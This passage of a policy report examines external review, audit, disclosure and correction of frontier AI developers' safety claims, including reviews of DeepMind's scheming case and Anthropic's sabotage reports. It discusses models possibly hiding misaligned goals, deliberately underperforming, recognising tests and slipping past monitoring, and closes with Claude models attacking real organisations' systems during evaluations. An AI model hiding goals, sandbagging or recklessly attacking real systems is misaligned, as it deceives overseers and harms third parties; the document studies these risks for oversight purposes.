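The severity ratings come from METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026). A significant issue adds meaningful uncertainty to a claim, and a critical issue is serious enough that the reviewer disagrees with the main conclusion.

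The reviewer is responsible for the quality of its review. If it missed the rewording because nobody opened the test plan, it should have to explain why nobody did. The developer is responsible for the claim, for the release and for giving the reviewer everything relevant. The safety officer can use the reviewer's agreement as evidence, but it cannot replace her signature, because an outsider may not know what the company left out. A verifier's signature under the FRONTIER Act would not change this.

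### The review of Google DeepMind's scheming case

In 2025, Google DeepMind published an argument that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by scheming (covertly pursuing aims its developer did not intend). *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield et al., 2026) describes how six outside reviewers assessed that argument, each working about one day a week for three months. They came from SaferAI, Arcadia Impact's AI Governance Taskforce and City St George's, University of London. They worked from published documents, though Google DeepMind clarified its main claim beforehand and had a chance to comment on a draft of the review.

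Google DeepMind argued that a misaligned model could cause severe harm only if it had at least basic situational awareness, meaning an understanding of what it is and where it is operating, and was as stealthy as the most skilled humans. The company's tests suggested that Gemini 2.5 Pro fell short, so the company concluded that the model could not cause such harm.

The reviewers set out to show that the system was unsafe, to counter the bias of people defending their own work. Each read the safety case alone and wrote down doubts before discussing it with the others. They then checked the logic of every step, independently worked out how an AI system used inside a company could cause severe harm, and read the sources Google DeepMind had cited. Finally, they wrote three counter-cases, which are structured arguments that the safety case fails.

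Several of the gaps they found concern the wording of the claim:

- Google DeepMind did not make clear whether anyone had used the case to decide on a release or whether it was a research exercise.
- It did not define "severe harm". The reviewers had to choose their own definition, which was losses above $1 billion, more than 100 deaths or thousands of casualties from a single incident.
- "Internal deployment" could mean use by Google DeepMind's staff or by all of Google's roughly 185,000 employees.
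- Readers could not tell whether the claim covered the model alone or the model with tools and memory.
- The company expected the case to hold for immediate successors within four months, but gave no measurable condition that would end it sooner. Developers are meanwhile working to improve planning and situational awareness, because these abilities make a product more useful.

The reviewers also challenged Google DeepMind's claim that a model would need exceptional stealth to cause severe harm, which rested on the reasoning that ordinary oversight stops all but the most skilled employees from doing so. Faulty software releases have caused large losses without any stealth. In July 2024, an update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and, by one estimate, caused losses of $2 billion or more in the UK alone. In 2012, a release at the trading firm Knight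 Capital sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes and cost over $460 million.

The Knight Capital loss falls short of the reviewers' $1 billion threshold, but the CrowdStrike case alone refutes the statement that people under ordinary oversight cannot cause severe harm. Both cases were accidents, so Google DeepMind could narrow its main claim to harm from scheming, as much of its paper already does. It would then need evidence that ordinary oversight catches deliberate harm more reliably than mistakes.

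Barrett and colleagues rated the test results as moderate support for the claim that the model did poorly on the tasks tested, but only weak support for the claim that it lacked the abilities that matter in real use. Google DeepMind had not ruled out that the model was deliberately underperforming. The company had listed some of the weaknesses in its argument but had not explained why the remaining risk was acceptable.

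These criticisms are harsh partly because the reviewers held the safety case to the standards for a deployment decision. Several of the gaps matter much less if the case was only research. The reviewers praised it as unusually explicit and thought its shortcomings reflected the state of the field. Some of the reviewers had also never worked on a safety case before.

They advise future reviewers to request the purpose of the case, definitions, a description of the system and its surroundings, an expiry condition and the developer's analysis of hazards. Reviewers should do their own risk analysis before reading the developer's, because it is hard to notice a missing hazard after studying someone else's list. The company should write the case and take responsibility for it, in a culture that does not blame people for finding faults. If some evidence must stay confidential, the company should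 state that it exists, explain what it supports and show it to trusted reviewers where possible.

The reviewers had so little contact with Google DeepMind that they wrote a definition, a description of the system and a hazard analysis that the developer should have supplied. They note that with closer contact they could have rejected the case early and asked for the missing material. Sending the case back is the right course before a signature, because a reviewer who fills the gaps is then judging their own work. It would also have saved time, since the reviewers already had many of their doubts when they first read the case.

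Time is a serious constraint. One round of this review took about four months of one person's work, spread over three months. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that major models come out roughly every 110 days. A reviewer who waited for the finished model would have no time for a second round. Developers could avoid this by sending the definitions, hazard analysis and test plan for review while the model is still in training.

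### METR's review of the sabotage report

METR had much more help when it reviewed Anthropic's report on sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. The report assessed the risk that the model's own actions would contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. Anthropic gave METR the full text, a draft critique by its own Alignment Stress-Testing team, and answers to more than two dozen questions. The review began on February 11, 2026, and METR sent Anthropic a draft two weeks later. Anthropic then revised its report, and METR (2026) published reviews of both versions on March 12.

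The public version of the report has five redactions. Anthropic said it removed text that would directly increase the risk of misuse, or that would reveal commercially sensitive information without enough benefit to the public. It asked reviewers to comment on these choices. METR accepted all five on balance, though it thought Anthropic could have published some of the information in one passage with little downside. The removed text did not greatly influence METR's conclusions.

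METR did not assess whether Anthropic should have published its private answers to questions, although some of them changed METR's mind. For example, Anthropic had scanned its training environments for incentives to seek power, and METR rated the lack of information about the scan as a significant issue. Anthropic then supplied more results and disclosed that the scan had failed on 4% of the environments. Anthropic staff had checked those environments and found that none looked more worrying than the rest, so METR lowered the issue to minor.

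| Anthropic's claim about Opus 4.6 | METR's view |
|---|---|
| The risk of catastrophe from its misaligned actions is very low but not negligible | Agrees, with significant issues in the reasoning |
| Each of eight routes to sabotage adds little risk | Agrees on five, mostly agrees on three |
| Current training is unlikely to produce dangerous, coherent misaligned goals | Agrees |
| The alignment assessment found no evidence of such goals | Agrees |
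| The model is very unlikely to be able to hide such goals from the assessment | Uncertain |
| The model's limits, together with safeguards, make ambitious harmful action very difficult | Agrees, with significant issues in the reasoning |

The claim METR was uncertain about is crucial, because finding no evidence of bad goals means little if the model could have hidden them. METR expected models to recognise Anthropic's artificial scenarios as tests, and it knew of some less serious misbehaviour that the assessment had missed. Its other major objection was that Anthropic had little evidence of the upper limit of the model's abilities and relied mainly on the survey of sixteen employees.

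As with automated research, METR agreed with the overall conclusion partly because public use of the model had been uneventful. A reviewer working before release would not have that evidence. METR's agreement therefore supports the claim that the model was safe in March more strongly than it supports the decision to release it in February.

The revision improved the report enough that METR withdrew two significant issues and six minor ones. One remaining issue was that METR wanted Anthropic to state that the conclusion depends on the assumption that no other major AI developer is using a Claude model at scale. A condition like this belongs in a signed claim so that the signatory knows when to reconsider.

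Anthropic also admitted privately that one experiment had methodological problems and had probably overstated the model's ability. METR became slightly less worried about that ability, but slightly more inclined to expect undetected mistakes in Anthropic's other experiments. A signatory should react the same way when someone corrects a single result in a long document.

### More access, and more redactions

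METR reviewed an earlier Anthropic report on sabotage in October 2025, for which it also received the unredacted text and an internal critique (METR, 2025). Its later reviews were more critical of the evidence. In its May 2026 review, which criticised the staff survey, METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed with Anthropic's conclusion based on the original evidence alone.

Two reviews of the August 2026 Risk Report followed. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, worked only from an internal copy of the report and called their review "relatively lightweight". In *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of July 15 was low, but thought it plausible that the models had crossed the company's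 early-warning threshold by then. METR's review came out in November, almost four months after that date.

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assesses the danger from misaligned AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI use internally. According to an announcement in Backlist's *METR’s first Frontier Risk Report*, the companies let METR test internal models and read the models' written reasoning.

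| Review in 2026 | What the reviewers saw | What the company could do |
|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind's scheming case, April | Published documents | Comment on a draft |
| Anthropic on sabotage, March | Unredacted report, internal critique, answers to questions | Redact or veto; one minor issue reworded |
| Anthropic on automated research, May | Supplementary document and material from the sabotage review | Redact or veto; nothing redacted |
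| Four companies' internal agents, May | Internal models and non-public evidence | Decide which non-public evidence METR could disclose, without editorial control |
| Anthropic on misalignment, October | Internal copy of the report | Redact or veto; nothing redacted |
| Anthropic on the pace of research, November | Extensive internal data and interviews | Redact non-public information |

Anthropic left METR's main conclusions about risk alone, but METR reports that the company used that last power to remove most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR was still able to publish a table describing which important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

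Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the redactions in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to speed up, which would increase the danger METR was worried about. He accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. His reason is plausible, but outsiders then have to trust METR about the evidence, which is still better than having to trust Anthropic alone.

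### Who pays, who chooses and who can publish

Dependence on developers for access may threaten AI reviewers' independence more than payment does. METR's *Updates* lists about $71 million in funding commitments over the six months to August 2026. Money on that scale makes a reviewer less dependent on any one client's fees, provided the donors have no stake in the companies. METR's *Featured Research* acknowledges that companies including Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI have provided access and tokens, the units in which developers measure use of a model. A reviewer can look for another donor, but only Anthropic can provide access to Anthropic's unreleased models. METR has repeatedly criticised Anthropic's evidence despite this dependence, which counts in METR's favour.

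A company that chooses its reviewer also influences which claims are examined properly. METR admits that it lacks expertise in fields such as cybersecurity and biological weapons, so if a company invites METR, someone else still has to review important parts of the Risk Report. Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) that the Long-Term Benefit Trust had not used its power to request an external review of the August report, and he thinks it should at least do so next time.

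Anthropic's contents list for the same report includes a section on Claude's own review of the misalignment assessment. Claude may well find errors that people missed, but it cannot count as an independent reviewer because the question is whether Claude models can be trusted.

If a company can veto publication of a review, readers can't learn much about how it uses that veto from the published reviews, because those are the ones it allowed. Anthropic reduced this problem by letting METR say publicly that a review was under way, so a missing review would have attracted attention. METR has said it wants future agreements to let companies redact sensitive information but not block a whole review. Larch's developer could go further by announcing the reviewer, the scope and a publication date before the work starts.

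### Internal audit

Outside reviewers see what a company shows them, often for only a few weeks, while internal auditors can follow its work all year and are supposed to have unrestricted access to information. Internal auditors report to the board, which gives them some independence from the executives whose work they check. Internal auditing as a discipline dates from the 1930s and is now standard in listed companies, financial firms and public bodies.

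An internal auditor examines whether the company's decision process works, rather than signing off on a model's safety. At Larch's developer, an auditor might ask who checks that test requests are independent and find that nobody has that job. Fixing this would protect every later test, while an outside reviewer who spotted the rewording might fix only that one test.

Gomez and colleagues compare three levels at which internal auditors could work:

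| Level | What auditors examine | Main advantage | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Tests of dangerous abilities, filters and refusals | Most direct evidence about the danger | Expensive, soon out of date and likely to delay releases |
| System | Access controls, monitoring and incident response | Shows whether controls work in practice | Touches critical infrastructure |
| Governance | Board oversight, release decisions and powers to override them | Cheapest and stays valid longest | Offers little evidence about the model itself |

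The company also has to decide who does the auditing. An in-house team keeps secrets inside the company but may be too close to the people it audits, while an outside firm looks more independent but creates more security risk. Gomez and colleagues favour an internal chief audit executive who brings in outside specialists. The executive can decide how much confidential material each specialist needs.

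Audits can be annual, quarterly, continuous or prompted by a particular problem. More frequent audits keep the findings current but take more of the safety team's time. Gomez and colleagues recommend different frequencies for different subjects. For example, Larch's developer might audit its approval rules once a year and its test methods before each major release.

Auditors may need anything from organisation charts and written procedures to staff interviews, test results, logs and code. An auditor who sees only the charts and procedures cannot tell whether staff follow them. Companies can protect the most sensitive material by giving auditors different levels of access, limiting how long access lasts, or having them work in a secure environment.

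The proposal draws on auditing standards and published research rather than a trial at an AI company. Internal auditors depend on the company for their salaries, and their independence may be hard to preserve in fast-moving, founder-run companies. Internal auditors are best placed to find weaknesses in how a company works, but outsiders deciding whether to trust the company will want someone else's opinion too.

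### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to embedding outside evaluators. The news agency ANI reported that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, pledged to match this. In principle, embedded evaluators could combine an auditor's access with an outsider's independence.

OpenAI has named the four organisations in its first phase and the areas they will assess. Anthropic described its terms of access in *An update on independent evaluators*. Jurkovic and colleagues began their review before that announcement and did not have the access it describes, though they expect different terms in future. METR's November assessment did not result from the pledge either. McCandlish calls it separate work that began well before, in the statement reproduced by ETV Bharat.

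Two earlier exercises suggest what embedding reviewers could achieve. METR reports that one of its employees spent three weeks testing Anthropic's monitoring of its internal AI agents. Later, an employee of METR and one of Redwood Research spent three weeks doing the same at OpenAI. In both exercises, the testers found previously unknown weaknesses, which a reviewer who only read documents would probably have missed.

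Evaluators embedded in a company for months may start to share its assumptions. QinetiQ was formally independent when it signed off the Nimrod safety case, but it failed to question the belief that the aircraft was already safe. Embedded evaluators should therefore be able to send objections directly to the signatory and the board before a release, and to publish if the company ends the arrangement early.

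### Private verifiers or government reviewers

Companies can withdraw voluntary pledges, so American lawmakers are considering compulsory reviews, but they disagree about who should carry them out. Obernolte and Trahan's FRONTIER Act relies on licensed private verifiers, an approach the non-profit Fathom also promotes. Representative Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, favours mandatory government review.

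OpenAI partly supports the use of private verifiers. Chris Lehane, its chief global affairs officer, told lawmakers in September that the company backs parts of the FRONTIER Act. CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* notes that OpenAI had never before backed a federal requirement for outside assessment. Anthropic's leaked draft bill was a variation on the Act. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, considers the draft stronger than the Act in some ways and weaker in others.

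The best argument for private verifiers is that they may be able to recruit the few people who can do this work. They can pay more than a government department, and a specialist who has seen how one developer's tests fail knows what to look for when reviewing another's. The government can still set the standards and revoke a bad verifier's licence. Private verifiers may also be less exposed to politics. ETV Bharat reports that the Trump administration has encouraged AI companies to police themselves, and a review office under such an administration might examine very little. Licensing offers only partial protection, because the same administration would issue the licences.

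The best argument for government review is that a government reviewer does not lose a client by objecting. Under the FRONTIER Act, developers would hire their own verifiers, so a strict verifier might get less work. Governments can also use secret intelligence about likely attackers, demand documents by law and stop a release. Since a catastrophe would harm people who never agreed to the risk, there is a good case for having someone answerable to voters decide whether to accept that risk.

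Britain's AI Security Institute shows that a government body can do serious technical work on frontier models, though it has no power to require access. A new American agency might have that power but lack the technical expertise, at least until it had hired enough specialists.

Congress could combine the two approaches by having private specialists do the reviews while the government pays them from a levy on the industry and assigns them to developers. Reviewers would then have no reason to please the developer. But this would not increase the number of qualified reviewers, and a government that wanted lenient reviews could still assign lenient reviewers.

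## Disclosing the basis for the conclusion

By the end of the review, the safety officer, the chief executive and the reviewer all know that Larch's first ransomware test consisted of 30 requests in ten wordings each, and that one objection is still open. A customer who reads in the system card that the safeguards fail on fewer than 1% of ransomware requests knows neither fact, and the company would have printed the same sentence if nobody had found the mistake.

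Samadi (2026), in *System Cards and the Public Form of AI Accountability*, argues that the main weakness of system cards is that they give readers the conclusion without enough of the reasoning behind it. Making the card longer doesn't necessarily help, because a company can publish two hundred scores without making clear which of them the release depended on.

### What a reader needs

The table lists what an outsider needs to trace a conclusion back to its basis. The examples are all invented and concern the other claim about Larch, that it cannot take over a well-defended company network without expert help.

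| Item | Too vague to use | Specific enough to question |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | "We tested Larch 3.2" | We tested a version two weeks older than the release, which has since had more training in programming |
| Method | "Realistic simulated networks" | Forty networks that lack the defences listed in the annex; success means control of the main server |
| Sample size | "Extensive testing" | Ten attempts on each network, run once |
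| Effort to draw out abilities | "Best-practice methods" | Full tools and no refusals, but no extra training for the task |
| Contrary results | Nothing | In 11 attempts, Larch failed only at the last step |
| Reliance on others | "We built a test" | A contractor built the networks, and we inspected five |
| Reviewers' access | "Outside experts reviewed the results" | One reviewer had four days with the logs and no access to the model |
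| Dissent | Nothing | One of our two security leads thinks ten attempts were too few |
| Conflicts of interest | Nothing | We paid the reviewer, and our test lead owns shares in the company |
| Residual risk | "The risk is low" | An attacker who can make hundreds of attempts might succeed |
| Who decided | "We determined" | The names of the officer who signed the claim and the executive who approved the release |

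The third column would take little time to write, because a careful signatory should already have all the information in it. Contrary results and dissent are the easiest items to leave out because a document looks complete without them. Anthropic included them when it published the raw answers to its second staff survey on automated research.

Readers also need to know what kind of evidence supports the conclusion. As Samadi points out, a benchmark score supports a limited statement about the tasks in the benchmark, while a successful attack by testers shows that a weakness exists but not how common it is. If a company reports that its safety board reviewed the release, readers learn that the company followed its procedure, but not whether the board looked carefully or agreed.

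Statements about outside testers are especially easy to misread. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025), Google DeepMind's outside testers choose their own methods, and the company pays them for their time. Google DeepMind's own experts then rate how serious the findings are and write the reports. This division may be sensible, because outsiders may not know how to apply the company's thresholds. But someone who reads only that independent experts tested the model will probably assume those experts also reached the conclusion.

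A signatory vouches for a particular text, so the card needs a date and a version number, and old versions must stay available. Samadi notes that OpenAI has begun presenting system cards as web pages, which are easier to navigate and update but make it harder to be sure that earlier claims have been preserved. If Larch's developer quietly changed "fewer than 1%" to "very few", nobody could hold the safety officer to the original.

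### What three sets of rules require

California, the European Union and the sponsors of the federal FRONTIER Act, which is still a bill, all want a report on each new model, but for different readers. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires a transparency report, which companies can publish as part of a system card. The *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), the EU's voluntary code for general-purpose AI (GPAI), calls for a Model Report.

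| | California SB 53, large developers | EU Code of Practice | FRONTIER Act bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main reader | The public | The AI Office; the public gets a summary in some cases | The public |
| Deadline | Release | Release, or up to 15 business days later in some cases | Release, or later if the first users are bound to secrecy |
| Model | Release date, languages, types of output, intended uses | All versions, how they differ, and how the company wants the model to behave | California's list, plus any substantial modification |
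| Methods | Summary of the risk assessments | How the company ran and scored each relevant test and drew out the model's abilities | Information on each risk assessment |
| Results | Summary | All relevant results, with at least five random samples from each test | Results of each assessment |
| Outside evaluators | How far they were involved | Their access, their available reports and why the company chose them | How far the company used them |
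| Why the risk is acceptable | Not listed | Detailed justification, with safety margins and the conditions that would undo it | Not listed |
| How the company decided | Not listed | Yes, including whether outsiders influenced the decision | Not listed |
| Dissent among staff | Not listed | Not listed | Not listed |

A developer could probably satisfy the Californian list by reporting that it had assessed cyber risk under its framework, found the model below its threshold and used two outside testers, without giving the number of tests. The federal list is nearly the same, but the bill would also require a machine-readable format, which would make successive releases easier to compare. Ziosi and colleagues write that California still has to decide, among other things, how detailed companies' frameworks should be, and the same choice arises for these reports.

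The European Model Report comes much closer to what a reader needs. The developer has to explain in detail why the risk is acceptable and when that explanation would stop holding, so the lapse conditions in Larch's claim would belong in the report. If the developer uses the 15-day extension, it must still immediately send its reasons for proceeding. Small companies may give less detail.

The random samples let officials catch mistakes that the developer hasn't noticed. If an official at the AI Office reads five of Larch's original 300 ransomware requests, chosen at random, the chance that at least two are wordings of the same request is about 27%. The AI Office can demand more samples, and with 15 the chance rises to 98%. This works only if the samples are random, because a developer who picked them by hand would naturally choose varied ones.

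The European report must describe how the company decided but, like the other two, need not name the person who accepted the risk.

All three reports are also tied to a model's release. Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues point out in *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* that Anthropic used Mythos Preview internally for at least six weeks before announcing it. Large developers send California summaries of the risks from internal use, but SB 53 exempts these summaries from the state's public-records law. The FRONTIER Act would create a similar confidential report, normally due every three months. The public learns about risks from internal use only if the company volunteers the information.

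Developers don't need a separate process for each of these rules. METR's example framework covers Model Reports for the EU, reports on internal use and published summaries in a single document.

### How well published reports do

For most of the history of system cards, outsiders had no agreed standard for judging them. McCaslin and colleagues (2025) supplied one in *STREAM (ChemBio)* for tests of whether a model could help someone make chemical or biological weapons. They had found that reports often gave too little information for outsiders to judge the quality of these tests. Their standard has 28 criteria in six categories, which cover the threat behind a test, its construction and grading, the effort to draw out the model's abilities, the model's results, the human results used for comparison, and the interpretation. It includes worked examples of reporting they consider exemplary.

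Developers can use STREAM as a checklist before they publish a report, and outsiders can use it to assess the report afterwards. It covers how well a test is reported, so a company could meet every criterion with a badly designed test, though readers would then have a good chance of noticing the flaws. McCaslin and colleagues expect to revise the standard as testing methods improve. The first version covers only one field, and Larch's ransomware claim falls outside it.

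A follow-up paper, *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025), compares three model reports from spring 2025 with the standard. The reports predate STREAM, so the comparison is best treated as a baseline for judging later reports.

The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compares what eight developers disclosed about their efforts to draw out their models' abilities. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, it found flexible limits on how much text the model could generate in cyber tests, and some biology results that counted a task as solved if any of five attempts succeeded. These details affect how readers should interpret a score. A score based on five attempts can't be compared with one based on a single attempt, because extra attempts raise the chance of at least one success.

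*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, by Alexander Wan, Kevin Klyman and colleagues, scores 13 developers out of 100 on a much broader range of disclosures about their models, including training data, computing power and use after release. The average score in this edition, published in December 2025, was 40, down from 58 in 2024. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. The researchers changed some indicators and added new companies, so the fall does not necessarily mean that the same companies became that much more secretive. A high score also does not guarantee that a safety conclusion is well supported, because a company can be open about its training data without explaining why it considers a risk acceptable.

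Khuu and colleagues' 2026 audit of the GPT-5 system card gave no overall score, but it is more relevant to sign-off than the index is because it examined individual claims.

Late publication used to be a more obvious fault than thin content. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro, which it called experimental, on March 25, 2025. It published the model card on April 16, after people had been using the model for three weeks. Critics complained that the six-page card contained little about dangerous capabilities. By November, Google's technical report included several pages on outside testing that the Future of Life Institute could draw on.

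OpenAI and Anthropic now generally publish a system card at launch, and SB 53 has required large developers to publish their risk summaries by release since January 2026. A company might still argue, as Google once did, that a preview isn't a release, because the law excludes cases where a developer shares a model mainly so that others can help develop or evaluate it. That would be a strained reading for a preview that thousands of people use for ordinary work. A card that appears on time but contains little is now the more likely problem.

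### Trade secrets and attackers

Full disclosure would sometimes do harm. If Larch's developer published the ransomware requests that came closest to defeating its filter, attackers would start with those. An exact description of the filter would help them too. If the developer published an expensive method for drawing out a model's abilities, competitors could copy it, which might make their models more dangerous as well as more profitable.

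These are good reasons to withhold particular details, but they don't apply to most items on the disclosure list. An attacker gains nothing from knowing that a reviewer disagreed, that the company paid that reviewer or that the chief executive approved the release. These facts may embarrass the company, but embarrassment is not one of the legal grounds for redaction.

Contrary results are harder to disclose. A sentence such as "Larch failed only at the last step in 11 attempts" shows companies that they should improve their defences, but also shows attackers that a few more attempts might work. The developer could publish the number and withhold the description of the steps, so that readers would know Larch came close to succeeding without learning how to make it succeed.

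The secrecy argument is also weaker for material that outsiders have already seen. The comparison of spring 2025 model reports notes that several developers share many evaluation details with national AI safety institutes and other selected organisations. These developers therefore have to explain why a wider group of experts may not see the same details. The explanation may be easy for a dangerous biology test, but it probably isn't for the number of people who took part.

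*Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) argues that thorough documentation is in the developer's interest. It cites research on nuclear security in which judges, lawyers and insurers confirmed that good governance records can reduce a company's exposure to liability and make insurance easier to get. The same research recommends records that satisfy outsiders while protecting sensitive information. That recommendation supports confidential disclosure better than publication, because an insurer can sign a confidentiality agreement and the public can't. But a frank account of dissent might help someone suing the company, so its lawyers may advise against writing one. If the company follows that advice, the safety officer loses the record that would have shown she took the objection seriously.

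### Redactions, annexes and full copies

A developer that has to withhold information can at least say that it has done so. The developer might write in Larch's system card: "We have removed four requests that nearly defeated the filter, because attackers could reuse them. The outside reviewer has read all four." Readers then know what kind of information is missing, why, and who has seen it. If the developer had deleted the passage without comment, readers would not know that there had been any near misses.

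SB 53 allows redactions necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. The developer must describe and justify each redaction as far as those concerns permit, and keep the removed text for five years. The law doesn't require the developer to send that text to the state, so an official would have to obtain it before comparing the redacted and full versions.

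The U.S. House of Representatives bill goes further and would require a developer that redacted its transparency report to send the Under Secretary of Commerce an unredacted copy. But the bill also adds "risk-prevention mechanisms" to the permitted grounds for redaction, and a developer could interpret that broadly enough to cover almost anything about how its safeguards work, including how often they fail.

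The bill allows the verifier's reports to have a confidential annex, which the developer can leave out of the public version if it describes and justifies the omission. The Under Secretary, the US Attorney General or a participating state attorney general could challenge a redaction as too broad. The Under Secretary would then have 30 days to review it, and could read the full report in private. Journalists, customers and researchers would have no right to start such a review. They also could not get the reports or supporting materials through the Freedom of Information Act, because the bill exempts both. The bill also allows redactions that protect personal information, so a developer might try to remove the name of the partner who signed.

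In Europe, the regulator sees far more than the public. The AI Office receives the full Model Report, with redactions only where national security law requires them. The developer publishes a summary "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce the risks. It may remove commercially sensitive information or details whose publication would weaken its safeguards, and the Code doesn't require it to mark what it removed. The developer doesn't have to publish a summary for a model that counts as similarly safe to, or safer than, an existing one.

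The public must trust the regulator because outsiders can't check whether the withheld evidence supports the conclusion, whether the developer left out an unfavourable test, or whether anyone at the regulator has read the annex. A regulator could help by publishing a short note for each model that states which withheld sections its staff examined and whether those sections changed their view. METR does something similar when it lists the important evidence it isn't allowed to discuss.

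Developers could also make it harder to alter the hidden text later without detection. At release, Larch's developer could publish a cryptographic hash of the full report, a short code that anyone with the file can compute and that changes if even one character is altered. If a court or regulator obtained the report two years later, it could compute the code again and check whether the text had changed. Until then, the published code would reveal nothing about the report's contents. A matching code couldn't prove that the report was accurate.

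### A sign-off statement for Larch

After the review, Larch's developer replaced the reworded requests with new ones and repeated the ransomware test. The safeguards again failed on none of the 300 requests. The left column of the table contains the safety officer's statement, with the question each sentence answers beside it. The names are invented. The developer would publish the statement in the system card and keep the test requests in a confidential annex.

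| Statement | Question it answers |
|---|---|
| Larch 3.2's safeguards on our public chat service fail on fewer than 1% of English requests for ransomware from people who cannot program. | What is the claim, and which model, setting and users does it cover? |
| They failed on none of 300 separately written requests, which supports that bound with 95% confidence. | What is the evidence, and how strong is it? |
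| Testers tried published jailbreaks but invented none. | How hard did anyone try to make the safeguards fail? |
| We discarded an earlier clean run because it reworded 30 requests. | Which results did the company leave out, and why? |
| I relied on the attached statements from our test engineer and statistician. | Whose work did the signatory accept? |
| A reviewer we paid read the plan and every reply but not the filter's code. | Who checked the work, what could they see, and who paid them? |
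| She objects that unskilled users could copy a skilled attacker's request, which we did not test. | Who disagrees, and about what? |
| I judge that other real requests resemble ours. | Which part depends on the signatory's judgement? |
| At 20,000 requests a month, almost 200 could still succeed. | What risk remains? |
| My pay does not depend on the launch. | Does the signatory gain from a favourable answer? |
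| This statement lapses on March 31, 2027, or earlier if the model, the filter or the published ways round it change. | When should readers stop relying on it? |
| Paul Brandt, chief executive, will decide on the release. | Who accepts the remaining risk? |
| Ruth Hale, safety officer, December 14, 2026. | Who answers for the claim, and from what date? |

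## Correcting a signed claim and answering for a false one

Four weeks after Ruth Hale signed the statement for Larch, an engineer discovers that the ransomware test ran with a stricter filter than the one on the public chat service. Nobody lied, and the safeguards did stop all 300 requests in the test. But Hale's claim was about the public service, so the test doesn't support it.

The team repeats the test with the public filter, and the safeguards fail four times. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is now about 3%. The claim of "fewer than 1%" could still be true, because safeguards with a failure rate of almost 1% would fail at least four times in about 35% of such tests. But the company no longer has good evidence for the claim, and customers are still reading it in the system card.

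### What reopens a claim

Hale had listed the conditions that would end her statement, such as a new model or a changed filter, but she had not thought of an error in the test. A claim should also reopen when the model shows an ability the testers missed, or an incident happens that the safety argument had ruled out. In *Safe, as They See It*, Brinsa (2026) adds changes in what a model is allowed to do. He thinks an approval should reopen if a company gives an agent access to a live database, or finds that a supposedly contained agent can reach the internet, even if the model is the same.

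Different people notice these events. A product team may loosen a filter without knowing that a safety claim depends on it, and a customer may be the first to see a new ability. So anyone should be able to ask the signatory to reopen a claim, and the signatory should have to answer in writing.

Most existing and proposed rules deal with incidents rather than with conclusions that have stopped being true.

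| Rule | What triggers the duty | Who must act | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code, Model Report | Reasonable grounds to think the case for accepting the risk no longer holds | Developer | A reasonable time, or before release if the developer is changing the model itself |
| EU Code, serious incidents | An incident involving the model | Developer | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| California SB 53 | A critical safety incident | Developer | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
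| New York RAISE Act | A safety incident | Developer | 72 hours |
| FRONTIER Act bill, incidents | Facts that support a reasonable belief that a critical incident occurred | Developer | 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
| FRONTIER Act bill, assessments | The verifier determines that an earlier conclusion no longer holds | Verifier | 7 days |

The European rule suits safety claims best because it applies to the reasoning behind them. Near misses can trigger it, as can new findings that a type of test poorly predicts real use. The developer must also record what changed and why. The rule's weakness is its vague deadline.

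The U.S. House of Representatives bill sets a seven-day deadline, but the seven days begin only when the verifier "determines" that a finding, a recommended fix or one of the developer's statements no longer holds. A verifier could therefore spend two months deciding without missing the deadline.

The bill requires developers to publish the regular assessments but not these supplemental reports, so an assessment could stay online after the government has learned that it is wrong, and the public might never find out. The bill also doesn't require a developer to correct a mistake it finds in its own published report on a model.

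American companies face a stricter rule for their accounts. Once a company concludes that investors should no longer rely on accounts it has published, it must announce this within four business days, even if the corrected figures will take months. An AI developer could do the same. On the day after the engineer's discovery, Hale could publish this notice:

"Please do not rely on our claim that Larch's safeguards fail on fewer than 1% of ransomware requests. We tested the wrong filter setting. We are repeating the test and checking which of our other claims rely on tests with the same setting."

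The new figures can follow when they are ready, and the notice should stay attached to the original statement.

### Anthropic's revised account

The most detailed correction by a developer in 2026 concerns the misconfigured evaluations in which Claude models broke into real organisations' systems. On July 30, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to operational failures and said Claude seemed to have attacked real targets because it believed they were part of a simulation. On September 9, Anthropic withdrew that explanation and concluded that the models had reasoned in a biased way, explaining away considerable evidence that the internet was real, and had pursued their task recklessly.

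Anthropic based its first explanation on what the models had written in their reasoning. For the second, it reran Mythos 5 from chosen points in the transcript and edited the evidence the model saw. Clearer evidence that the systems were real hardly changed the model's behaviour, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Other copies of Mythos 5, shown the same outputs without the earlier context, were much more likely to recognise a real system. Anthropic admits that it should not have made such strong claims "based solely on what Claude said it believed".

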